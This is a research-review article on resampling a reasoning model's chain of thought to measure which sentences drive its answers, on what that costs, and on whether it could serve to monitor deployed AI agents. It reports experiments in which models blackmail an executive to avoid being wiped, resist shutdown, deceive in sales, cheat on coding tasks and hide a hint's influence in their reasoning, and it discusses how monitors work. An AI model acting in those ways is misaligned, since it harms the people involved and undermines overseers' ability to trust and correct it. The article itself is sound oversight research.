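# The compute cost of resampling a model's reasoning, and whether it could monitor deployed AI agents

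## What resampling a reasoning trace measures

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train models to do this because the written steps raise accuracy on hard problems, especially in mathematics and science. These steps are called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, in which one special marker opens the trace, another closes it, and the answer follows. People who want to know why a model gave an answer, or whether an AI agent is about to do something harmful, often start by reading the trace. But reading it doesn't show them which sentences affected the answer, and many sentences in a long trace have very little effect.

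Resampling measures how much a sentence in a reasoning trace affects the model's final answer. A researcher cuts the trace at a chosen sentence, has the model generate the rest again many times, and counts how often it reaches each answer. If the counts change sharply once a particular sentence is included, that sentence influenced the answer. The method takes a lot of compute, which is the main reason to doubt that anyone could use it to monitor deployed AI agents.

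### One trace among many

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens.

A single random draw while a model is generating text can determine its final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the current British head of state. It may first write that the current year is 2021, which leads to Queen Elizabeth, or 2024, which leads to King Charles. In both cases the model is nearly certain by the time it writes the name, so its confidence in the last few words does not show that the answer depended on the earlier draw.

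A single forward pass (one run of the network over existing text) is deterministic and can be analyzed directly, but a reasoning model's computation involves thousands of random draws, so the same question can produce different traces and different answers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that a single trace is an inadequate basis for any claim about what caused an answer. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bogdan and Macar propose fixing the trace up to some sentence, which defines a probability distribution over everything that could come after it.

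The prefix is the part of the reasoning trace that stays fixed during resampling. A rollout is one complete continuation from the prefix to a final answer, and the original trace is only one of many possible rollouts. The outcome distribution is the share of rollouts that end in each answer. If 70 of 100 rollouts from a prefix end in "20" and 30 end in "19", the outcome distribution at that point is 70 percent "20" and 30 percent "19".

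Repeating this at every position in a trace gives a curve. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew 200 rollouts at every position in the traces of two 8-billion-parameter models, and 1,000 at every position for two of the questions. With that many rollouts, the curve is flat or drifts slowly over long stretches and jumps at a few places, called forking points. Most of the jaggedness seen with fewer rollouts was sampling noise. This makes it more plausible that a handful of sentences are decisive, though the questions were short multiple-choice problems.

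### From rollouts to a score

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the idea to give each sentence a score, which they call counterfactual importance. They calculate it in three steps.

Resampling starts by generating two batches of rollouts for a sentence in the trace. To show what happens without the sentence, the model generates 100 rollouts from the prefix that stops just before it. The model continues from there and need not write the original sentence again. To show what happens with the sentence, it generates 100 more from the prefix that includes it. Each batch can be used for two sentences, since the rollouts that keep sentence 12 are also the rollouts without sentence 13.

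The second step compares the two outcome distributions by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over possible answers *a*, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*a*) × ln( P(*a*) / Q(*a*) )

P is the distribution of answers without the sentence, and Q is the distribution with it. Each answer contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its share in P to its share in Q, multiplied by its share in P. The score is the sum of these contributions, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

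Suppose, as an invented example, that without the sentence 30 of 100 rollouts reach the right answer and 70 reach a wrong one, while with it 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = −0.294 + 0.877 = 0.583. A sentence that raised the number of right answers only from 50 to 55 would score about 0.005. That score alone would not be evidence of an effect, because two batches of 100 rollouts from the same distribution differ by about 0.01 on average by chance.

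The measure has no sign, so a sentence that makes a correct answer more likely can score the same as one that makes it less likely. Bogdan and colleagues plot plain accuracy in their figures because they find it more intuitive. If an answer appears in samples without the sentence but never in samples with it, the ratio becomes infinite, so anyone working from raw counts has to add a small correction.

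The third step deals with repetition. When the model writes the missing sentence again, or a paraphrase of it, the "without" batch contains rollouts that aren't really without it, and these say little about whether the sentence matters. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts whose replacement sentence has a different meaning. They use a small network to turn each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, and they compare lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. Counterfactual importance is then

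importance(S) = D( answers without S, where the replacement differs in meaning ‖ answers with S )

The threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' data. A replacement therefore counts as "different in meaning" if it is less similar to the original than the typical replacement is, and about half of all replacements fail the test by construction. When the context nearly determines the next sentence, as in the middle of a calculation, few replacements differ enough to pass, so few rollouts remain. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten remaining rollouts. With ten, chance alone adds roughly 0.05 to the score.

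Resampling a sentence is better than editing the trace by hand because the model writes the replacement itself, continuing from the preceding text. Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from that text, as is the case for resampled sentences. A sentence that is handwritten or taken from a different context is off-policy. If a researcher inserts text that the model would never write, the model may react more to the strangeness of the text than to its meaning.

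The filter checks only the sentence in the chosen position, but a model that skips an idea there may still state it two sentences later. The score then understates how much the idea mattered. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally examine this kind of self-correction.

### Forcing an answer instead

Forced answering is an older way to test a partial reasoning trace, and it takes less compute than resampling. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut each trace after every sentence and prompted the model to answer immediately. They reasoned that if the answer stops changing before the trace ends, the rest of the trace is post-hoc, meaning the model produced it after the conclusion was already inevitable.

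Researchers still use forced answers to study reasoning, on much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and to GPT-OSS 120B. On a test of general knowledge, the forced answer matched the model's final answer at a high rate from the start of the trace. On graduate-level science questions, the match rate began near chance and rose gradually. Datta and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the forced answer changed during the trace in only 32 percent of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. When the task was to pick one tool from a fixed set, a routine step for an AI agent, the forced answer almost never changed.

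A forced answer shows only what the model would reply if stopped at that point, so those results don't show that the trace has no effect on the final answer. Resampling shows what answer the model is likely to reach if it continues, which may be different. Suppose the model writes a plan early in the trace that reliably leads it to the decisive calculation much later. Forced answers will be wrong at every point before the calculation. Judging by them, we would attribute the correct answer entirely to the calculation and overlook the plan that led to it.

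Bogdan and colleagues ran forced answering on their own traces to see how much this matters. They interrupted the model at each sentence, appended the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and collected 100 answers. This method ranked sentences that carry out computations highest, while counterfactual importance gave a different ranking. The appended words are also off-policy text, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that this is partly why, in smaller models, forced answering does worse than a classifier that reads the model's internal states.

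### Twenty bits or nineteen

Bogdan and colleagues work through one example in detail: how many binary digits, or bits, does the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 have?

The hexadecimal number 66666₁₆ has 19 bits. Multiplying its five digits by four bits each gives 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's trace gives the wrong answer, 20, at sentence 8 (the numbering starts at zero) and repeats it at sentence 11, after a question about whether the four-bit rule always holds. Sentence 12 is a proposal to check the answer by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero that might affect the count. Sentence 13 reads, in part, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal".

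The share of rollouts that end in the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. A careful reader looking for the turning point would quite likely choose sentence 12 instead, because it names the exact flaw in the first answer.

After deciding to convert the number to decimal, the model gets 419,430. That lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the number needs 19 bits, a result the trace reaches at sentence 41. The model then notices that this conflicts with 20 bits, repeats the whole conversion, and finds the explanation, a leading zero, only at sentence 66. The rollouts settle on the right answer for good only after sentence 73, long after "19" first appears in the text.

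Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three led to wrong answers. In one of those three, the model starts by observing that the first digit is 6, "which in binary is 0110", so it reached a wrong answer even after writing out the leading zero. In one of the two that led to the right answer, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first. This means the same as sentence 13, and the third step is meant to discard such replacements.

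Forced answering does not detect the turning point at sentence 13, because the model has calculated nothing new by then and the only answer in the text is 20. If it has to answer there, it can't use a conversion it hasn't done yet.

### Which sentences score highest

The wider results come from one main model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and 10 problems from a standard set of competition mathematics. For each problem, Bogdan and colleagues took one trace with a correct final answer and one with an incorrect final answer, 20 in all. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to sort the sentences into eight categories by function.

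Sentences that state a plan, and sentences that express uncertainty or backtrack ("Wait, I made a mistake"), had consistently higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall facts or carry out computations. Computation was the largest category, with about a third of all sentences. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same ordering on the same ten problems. Two other measures in the paper, based on the model's attention patterns, also identify planning and backtracking sentences as important.

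A sentence with a low counterfactual importance score can still be necessary to the answer. In the bits problem, the answer depends on multiplying 6 by 65,536 correctly. But the model nearly always does that multiplication once it has decided to convert to decimal, so the decision scores high and the multiplication scores low. The scores are therefore useful for finding where a trace could have gone another way, but not for checking its arithmetic.

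The choice of problems also limits how widely the finding applies. Bogdan and colleagues tried the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and picked ten that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They also left out every sentence after the point where more than 98 percent of rollouts agreed. Both choices are sensible, since no sentence can change an outcome that is already certain, but the resulting ranking only describes small models on problems they solve some of the time. There may be few important sentences on the easy questions where Boppana and colleagues could force the final answer from the start.

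Boppana and colleagues also found that in DeepSeek-R1's traces on the general-knowledge test, backtracking and similar moments were about twice as common when the model's internal confidence was not consistently high, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. But shifts in confidence sometimes came before such sentences and sometimes after, and the pattern changed with the model and the dataset. The causal role of any particular "Wait" therefore still needs to be tested by resampling it.

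Bogdan and colleagues also use rollouts to measure a sentence's effect on later sentences, not just on the final answer. They subtract how often a later sentence appears without the earlier one from how often it appears with it. In a problem about counting the 4s and 8s in a book's page numbers, a sentence that planned to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of a later "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. The sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the chance of a later recheck by 0.22. Stating a total seems to make the model less likely to check its count, and in this trace the final answer was wrong.

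### From answers to actions

The outcome can also be an action. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or an email account, and rollouts from a prefix of its trace would show how often the agent goes on to delete a folder or send a message that nobody asked for. Resampling might therefore become a form of oversight, for which the time available matters as much as the compute required.

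Blocking monitoring holds an action until a check has finished, so the agent waits for as long as the check takes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an example in the coding agent Claude Code, where a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), safe actions go ahead, and when the check blocks a risky one, the agent looks for another approach. Delayed monitoring lets the action happen and checks it soon afterwards, while someone can still stop the agent or undo some of the damage. Offline monitoring analyses stored traces with no deadline. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* uses "offline" more broadly for any review after the action, which includes delayed monitoring.

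Bogdan and Macar suggest that their method's results could serve as ground truth that others use to build techniques that scale. Whether resampling could do more than that depends on how far its compute and running time can be reduced. How much of the causal evidence could an overseer obtain while an agent waits, how much soon after the agent has acted, and how much only from stored traces?

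## Case studies: what resampling has shown that reading the trace did not

Resampling is worth its compute only if it reveals something that a careful reader of the trace would miss. The best evidence that it does comes from *Thought Branches*. Macar and colleagues resampled traces that end in blackmail, tested whether handwritten sentences can replace resampled ones, and tracked the influence of a hint that the model never mentions.

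### Why the model blackmails

The blackmail scenario comes from a 2025 Anthropic study. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that the firm will wipe it at 5pm, that only Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, can stop this, and that Johnson is having an affair. Alex's session starts at 4:53. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe.

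In the reasoning before the threat, models write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader might naturally take as the motive. Anthropic's announcement of the study, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributed blackmail and similar behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning". Some researchers use a second model to read the trace. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a language model does this to determine whether a "self-preservation instinct" drove the decision, although its detailed instructions are only to check whether the decision itself contains a self-preserving action or statement.

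Macar and colleagues tested the motive on four open reasoning models, from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model up to DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they generated 20 traces that ended in blackmail, then 100 rollouts at every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini judged which rollouts ended in blackmail and labeled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

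At first this produced nothing useful. Counterfactual importance was roughly the same for every kind of sentence, because when resampling removed the idea of exposing the affair from one sentence, the model could easily generate it again a few sentences later.

### Removing an idea for good

Macar and colleagues measured an idea's resilience, meaning how hard it is to remove from the trace. Their procedure cuts the trace just before a sentence, generates a new continuation, and searches it for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, the procedure cuts just before the matching sentence and repeats. Resilience is the number of rounds the idea survives.

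They then defined a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where the idea never comes back:

importance++(S) = D( outcomes when nothing like S appears from that point on ‖ outcomes with S )

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, and their content disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003, below the chance level of about 0.01. Sentences that identify leverage or make a plan were harder to remove, and planning sentences had clearly higher importance++.

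The high score for planning should be discounted somewhat, because it comes partly from how the stricter score is calculated. That score discards every rollout in which a plan similar to the removed one appears later. If the removed sentence is the plan to send Johnson a threatening email, a rollout that ends in a threatening email will usually contain a similar plan. The filter therefore removes blackmail rollouts more often than others, which raises the score for planning.

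The result for self-preservation doesn't have this weakness. If self-preservation sentences only accompanied blackmail, the same filter would tend to raise their score too, but it stayed near zero. Macar and colleagues also tried adding self-preservation sentences to traces, and the blackmail rate barely changed, whether the sentences were handwritten or resampled.

The labels make the finding harder to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to label a plan as self-preservation if it emphasized survival, so that category should have captured some of the influence of planning. But one of the standard examples of a planning sentence is a plan to expose the affair "unless he cancels the wipe", which is plainly an attempt to survive. Sentences that openly declared a will to survive scored near zero, but the aim of surviving also appears in sentences with other labels.

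### The threat is still in the prompt

The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt when "My primary goal is survival" is removed from the trace. If those emails already make the stakes obvious, the sentence adds nothing and would score near zero even in a model that blackmails only because of the wipe. Macar and colleagues suggest that such sentences are post-hoc rationalizations, but redundancy with the prompt would explain the same numbers.

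Experiments that change the prompt suggest the threat does matter. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had simulated users ask 15 tool-using models to make decisions about the models themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown. Self-preserving behavior blocked the outcome the user needed in 24 percent of episodes when the agent faced deletion and in 12 percent when it faced only a restriction. These scenarios differed from the blackmail one, but a sentence-level analysis would have missed the effect in them too, because the cause is in the prompt.

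The wording of the blackmail prompt may also matter. Macar and colleagues' version tells the model to consider "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes a commentator discussing a test, which suggested that self-preservation in the original study depended on a single line with this wording. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that Qwen models blackmailed in 11 of 60 samples when the system prompt gave no goal, and in 23 of 60 when it gave the goal of putting practical results before ethics.

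However, a threat of shutdown may not be necessary for models to use sensitive information coercively. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Gomez found Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 doing so even with no conflict over goals and no imminent threat to their autonomy.

A cause can also act inside the network without appearing in the text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to desperation. An early version of the model blackmailed in 22 percent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening a "calm" pattern lowered it. In coding tasks that the model could not solve honestly, more "desperate" activity led to more cheating, sometimes while the reasoning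 read as composed and methodical. Resampling sentences can't isolate a cause like that because no sentence expresses it.

I would therefore read the blackmail result narrowly.

The rollouts support the claim that these models' stated will to survive has almost no effect on whether they blackmail. They don't test whether the prospect of being wiped makes blackmail more likely, which would require changing the prompt.

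### Handwritten sentences

Typing a sentence into a trace is much simpler than resampling until the model writes one like it, so it matters whether the two methods give the same answer. Macar and colleagues compared them in the blackmail scenario and a whistleblowing scenario. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as ones that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative.

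The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model generate candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the final decision. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

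The immediate effects differ much less. Macar and colleagues also classified how the model responded right after each insertion, and repeated this on mathematics problems. The table leaves out cases where the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changes | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
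| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the plan almost as often as a resampled one. The final decision hardly changed, so the model presumably returned to its old plan later. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan most often, so it is far from clear that resampling has an advantage there. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

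Their March 2026 slides give two reasons, labeled ["not me" and "not relevant"](#), why a model might ignore or overwrite a foreign sentence.

The "not me" explanation looks weak. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four large open models that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models detected changes only slightly better than chance, and without the warning they did no better than chance. They were about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own. But when told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it between 42.5 and 89.5 percent of the time, which fits the "not relevant" explanation better. A model could still react to a strange sentence without being able to report it.

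A simpler possibility is that one sentence has little effect because the rest of the trace also influences the decision. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested a command-line agent that was deciding whether to move a file. Editing the agent's finished reasoning changed the probability of the command 23 to 28 percent as much as swapping the whole trace did, and it changed the agent's preferred choice in only one case. The agent did no further reasoning after the edit, so error correction can't explain that result. Larger transplants of reasoning do redirect agents. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model navigating a small grid followed reasoning taken from a different decision when they forced it to choose a move.

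Handwritten edits can also have strong effects. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Nearly every answer included Einstein. They then started the trace with a handwritten thought about avoiding him, and did the same for the expected item in 49 other lists. Mentions of the expected items fell by 56 to 93 percentage points.

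That thought was a direct instruction at the start of the trace, on a question with no correct answer. Inserting "But I'm not sure" halfway through a plan is a much weaker intervention. The finding that off-policy edits have small effects therefore holds for short, vague deterrents added when a decision is already under way. If such an edit has no effect, that is poor evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

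Asking the model is no substitute for resampling either. When Hao and colleagues asked why the expected item was missing, the three models' answers acknowledged the influence of the most extreme thoughts in only 1, 5 and 18 percent of cases, and usually gave an unrelated reason.

### A hint the model never mentions

Macar and colleagues' third study concerns an influence that the trace omits, unlike the misleading sentences in the blackmail traces, which a reader can see. They gave the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs that gave the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one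 trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

They then cut that trace after its first sentence, pasted the sentence under the same question without the hint, and generated 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The model generating the rollouts never saw the hint, so any increase in how often it gave the hinted answer had to come from the pasted reasoning.

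In most traces, the share of hinted answers rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence that carried the hint's influence. Each step leaned slightly toward the hinted answer, and none was so illogical that the model without the hint immediately backtracked. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30 percent less often when the model had a hint, and a reader can't tell from the trace which doubts are missing.

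A search for forking points would work on traces like those Bigelow and colleagues studied, but it would find little in many of the hinted traces.

*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* repeats the procedure by pasting the same traces into two smaller models. On the 28 questions the two studies share, the original model chose the hinted answer 30 percent of the time with no pasted text and 99 percent with the full trace. On a set of 36 questions, the rate rose from 29 to 93 percent for a related 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 31 to 77 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, which is from a different family. The paper also reports that the original data contains duplicates, with 47 entries covering only 38 different questions.

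In a control from the same write-up, correct traces pulled the small models toward the right answer about as strongly as biased traces pulled them toward the wrong one. Models tend to follow the reasoning they receive, so a nearly complete argument for (B) will usually produce (B). The end of these curves is therefore less informative than the gradual climb before it.

A second model, Qwen3-1.7B, resisted some of the biased traces, but mainly on questions where it already favored the correct answer. On others it favored the hinted answer and resisted the correct trace, so its resistance was not a reliable sign of biased reasoning.

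### Detecting harm and explaining it

The plan to threaten Johnson is written explicitly in the blackmail traces, so a reader can see that something is wrong without 100 rollouts per sentence. A monitor that flags talk of survival might also work well, because a sentence can predict blackmail without causing it. Resampling is more useful for fixing the behavior. A developer who trusted the stated motive might train the model to stop writing about survival, which would probably leave the blackmail rate unchanged.

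On the hinted questions, reading the trace for a single decisive lie would fail, but so would ordinary resampling, because every rollout would still have the hint in its prompt. Macar and colleagues could measure the hint's influence because they knew about it and could remove it. An overseer who doesn't know what biased the model has to guess possible causes and test them one at a time.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated that kind of search. The system looks for unexpected behavior, then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and sampling the model again to see whether the behavior changes. Each edit's effect was measured over 30 responses. Such a search could have directly tested the effect of the shutdown emails in the blackmail prompt, which removing sentences from the trace could not do.

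Resampling may matter more for agents than for chatbots, because much of what agents read comes from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) examined cases where a model tailored its answer to a stated or implied preference. Under the default system prompt, every model tested was less likely to acknowledge this in its reasoning when the preference came from a tool's output than when it came from the user's message. The study did not establish how much the reasoning affected the answers.

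Macar and colleagues describe their self-preservation finding as a null result from outside the model, which can't rule out a motive that doesn't appear in the text. They also note that most of their experiments concern a few specific prompts. The blackmail prompt is highly contrived. The chief executive is on a ten-hour flight, the rest of the leadership is in a meeting, and, according to one email, any other candidate for Johnson's job would probably act the same way. A real agent would usually have more options, and its reasoning might depend on different sentences. Macar and colleagues name computational cost as the method's main limitation, and for now consider it better suited to offline analysis than to real-time monitoring.

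## What a full analysis costs in tokens, time and money

Macar and colleagues expect refinements to substantially reduce the compute that resampling needs, for instance by choosing which positions in a trace get the most rollouts. Whether that would be enough for live oversight depends on how much compute resampling needs now, which can be estimated from the published averages.

### Thirty million tokens for one trace

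Suppose a trace has T tokens in N sentences, and a researcher generates R rollouts from the start of every sentence. A rollout from the first sentence has to write the whole trace again, which takes about T tokens, while a rollout from the last sentence writes almost nothing. If sentences are about equally long, and a rollout is on average as long as the text it replaces, the average rollout has T/2 tokens. There are R × N rollouts, so

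total tokens ≈ R × N × T/2

The overhead ratio is the number of tokens spent on analysing a trace divided by the number of tokens in it:

overhead ratio ≈ R × N/2

Bogdan and colleagues analysed traces that averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence (R = 100). That makes 14,420 rollouts per trace, with an average length of 2,104 tokens, or about 30 million tokens. This is about 7,200 times as many tokens as the original trace. For all twenty traces, the formula gives about 600 million tokens.

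Multiplying two averages makes this estimate too low. A long trace has both more sentences and longer rollouts, so it adds more to the total than a short trace saves. Judging by the confidence intervals that Bogdan and colleagues report, trace lengths varied enough to put the true average roughly 15 percent above the estimate. The formula also leaves out the tokens for the final answer after each trace and for any second model that judges the outcomes, as GPT-4.1-mini did in the blackmail study.

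Because neighboring sentences share a batch, about 145 batches are enough for 144 sentences, and the formula already includes this saving.

The meaning filter, by contrast, increases the number of rollouts needed. About half of the "without" rollouts fail it, so a researcher who wants 100 usable ones has to generate about 200. In the middle of a calculation, where perhaps one replacement in ten passes, it would take 1,000. Fewer rollouts fail for planning and backtracking sentences.

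The discarded rollouts still count in the "with" batch for the preceding sentence, so a researcher can't save tokens by stopping a rollout as soon as its first sentence turns out to be a paraphrase without giving up the shared batches.

A monitor that scored every sentence as the model wrote it would run the same 145 batches of rollouts as an analyst working from the stored trace, one at the end of each sentence. Live analysis may even need more rollouts, because an analyst can find and skip long stretches where the outcome distribution stays flat only once the trace is finished.

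### Longer traces

The overhead ratio grows with the number of sentences, so it is higher for longer traces. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, a sentence has about 29 tokens, so N is about T/29 and the total is about R × T²/58 tokens. Doubling the length of a trace doubles the overhead ratio and quadruples the total. The table applies the formula to four trace lengths, with 100 rollouts per sentence.

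| Trace length (tokens) | Sentences | Rollouts | Tokens generated | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 3,400 | 1.7 million | 1,700 |
| 4,208 | 144 | 14,400 | 30 million | 7,200 |
| 16,000 | 548 | 54,800 | 440 million | 27,400 |
| 64,000 | 2,193 | 219,300 | 7 billion | 110,000 |

The bottom rows matter most for oversight, because agents that work for hours write far more than a model solving a competition problem. A researcher would resample a trace of 64,000 tokens only at paragraph breaks, or at a sample of sentences, and accept a coarser result.

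### What researchers have actually spent

Recorded totals are in the range the formula suggests. Bigelow and colleagues generated 1.77 billion tokens to analyse 100 questions on two models, which is almost 9 million tokens per trace. Where the model gave several possible next tokens a probability of at least 5 percent, they drew 200 continuations for each, so many positions had more than 200 in total. On one of the two models, a non-reasoning model that writes shorter answers, they also cut the text at every token rather than every sentence.

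Bigelow and colleagues stopped continuations at 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other to keep the total number of tokens from growing further. In Bogdan and colleagues' study, a limit of 1,536 tokens would cut off many rollouts that start in the first half of a typical trace.

The largest total comes from *The Point of No Return* (2026), in which Merrill and Srivastava looked for the sentence at which a model becomes likely to deceive. They tested four open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, in five situations where deception is advantageous, such as a bluffing card game and the sale of a used car with hidden defects. They did not instruct the models to deceive. At selected points in each trace, they generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception.

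Merrill and Srivastava used 91.5 billion tokens on 100,000 traces, or about 915,000 per trace. That is a thirtieth of the estimate for a full analysis of one of Bogdan and colleagues' traces, because Merrill and Srivastava used shorter traces and analysed them less densely. Their average trace had about 55 sentences, and a search procedure picked 14 or 15 points in each trace. At 50 rollouts per point, that is about 730 rollouts per trace. Running 100 rollouts at every sentence would have taken about 5,500.

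The same figures allow a rough check of the assumption that a rollout is as long as the text it replaces. Merrill and Srivastava sampled 94.1 million continuations, averaging about 970 tokens each. Their traces average about 725 words, or perhaps 950 tokens, so under that assumption a continuation from the middle should have about 475 tokens, roughly half the actual average. The token total may include answers as well as reasoning, and a few very long rollouts can raise an average considerably. Still, the T/2 in the formula may well be too low, which would make the estimate of 30 million tokens too low as well.

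Sampling settings also affect the length of continuations. In a test on 100 short traces from the card game, Merrill and Srivastava cut each trace near its midpoint and tried 18 combinations of temperature and two related settings. The most conservative combination produced continuations of 381 tokens on average, and the one with the most varied sentences produced 558. A researcher building a dataset can choose a combination that produces shorter continuations, as long as they vary enough. An overseer has less freedom, because rollouts generated under settings other than the deployed agent's would show what a slightly different agent does.

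### From tokens to dollars

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so its cost is mainly the cost of hardware. Merrill and Srivastava ran 24 graphics processors (GPUs) with 48 gigabytes of memory each, continuously for about six weeks. They used about 24,000 GPU-hours and averaged 3.8 million tokens per GPU-hour. At that rate, a full analysis of the average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study would take about 8 GPU-hours. Assuming a GPU of this kind rents for one dollar an hour, the analysis would cost about $8, or 26 cents per million tokens. Larger models cost more per token, and the blackmail study included models with more than 200 billion parameters, which wouldn't fit on one of these GPUs.

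A GPU in this project averaged about 1,050 tokens a second, while a single stream of text from a large model is usually much slower, perhaps 50 to 100. The higher rate depends on batching, which means generating many texts at once on the same chip. A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, but it can use one reading to add a token to dozens of texts. Resampling suits batching well because the rollouts in a batch are independent of each other and start from the same prefix.

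A frontier model costs far more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $40 per million output tokens, which the model writes, and $8 per million input tokens, which it only reads. At the output price, the original 4,208-token trace costs 17 cents and the 30 million tokens of rollouts cost $1,214.

A model has to process a prefix before continuing from it, and the provider charges for this as input. The prefixes average 2,104 tokens, so 14,420 rollouts add another 30 million input tokens, or $243. With prefix caching, the provider processes each prefix once and stores the internal results, which later rollouts load instead of recomputing. Reading from this cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, which reduces the $243 to about $6.

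A provider may also discount work that can wait for spare capacity. This is called batch processing, but the term refers to scheduling here, not to requests sharing a chip. Anthropic charges half the standard price for such work on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the previous generation. It also sells a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. The table compares these options for one trace, on the assumptions that the batch discount also applies to Fable 5.2, that fast mode doubles the price of cache reads, and that storing the prefixes costs only a few cents.

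| Claude Fable 5.2 | Reading prefixes | Writing rollouts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no caching | $243 | $1,214 | $1,456 |
| Standard, with caching | $6 | $1,214 | $1,220 |
| Batch processing, with caching | $3 | $607 | $610 |
| Fast mode, with caching | $12 | $2,427 | $2,439 |

Caching lowers the bill by only 16 percent here, because nearly all the money goes on generating new text. It saves much more when the model has a long context to process before it starts to reason. An agent halfway through a programming job might have 100,000 tokens of files and earlier messages in its context. Processing those again for each of 14,420 rollouts would cost about $11,500, compared with about $290 to read them from a cache. Cached text also expires. Anthropic's price list for the previous generation has separate rates for storing it for five minutes and for an hour, so an analyst who spreads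 the work over several days must pay to store it again each time.

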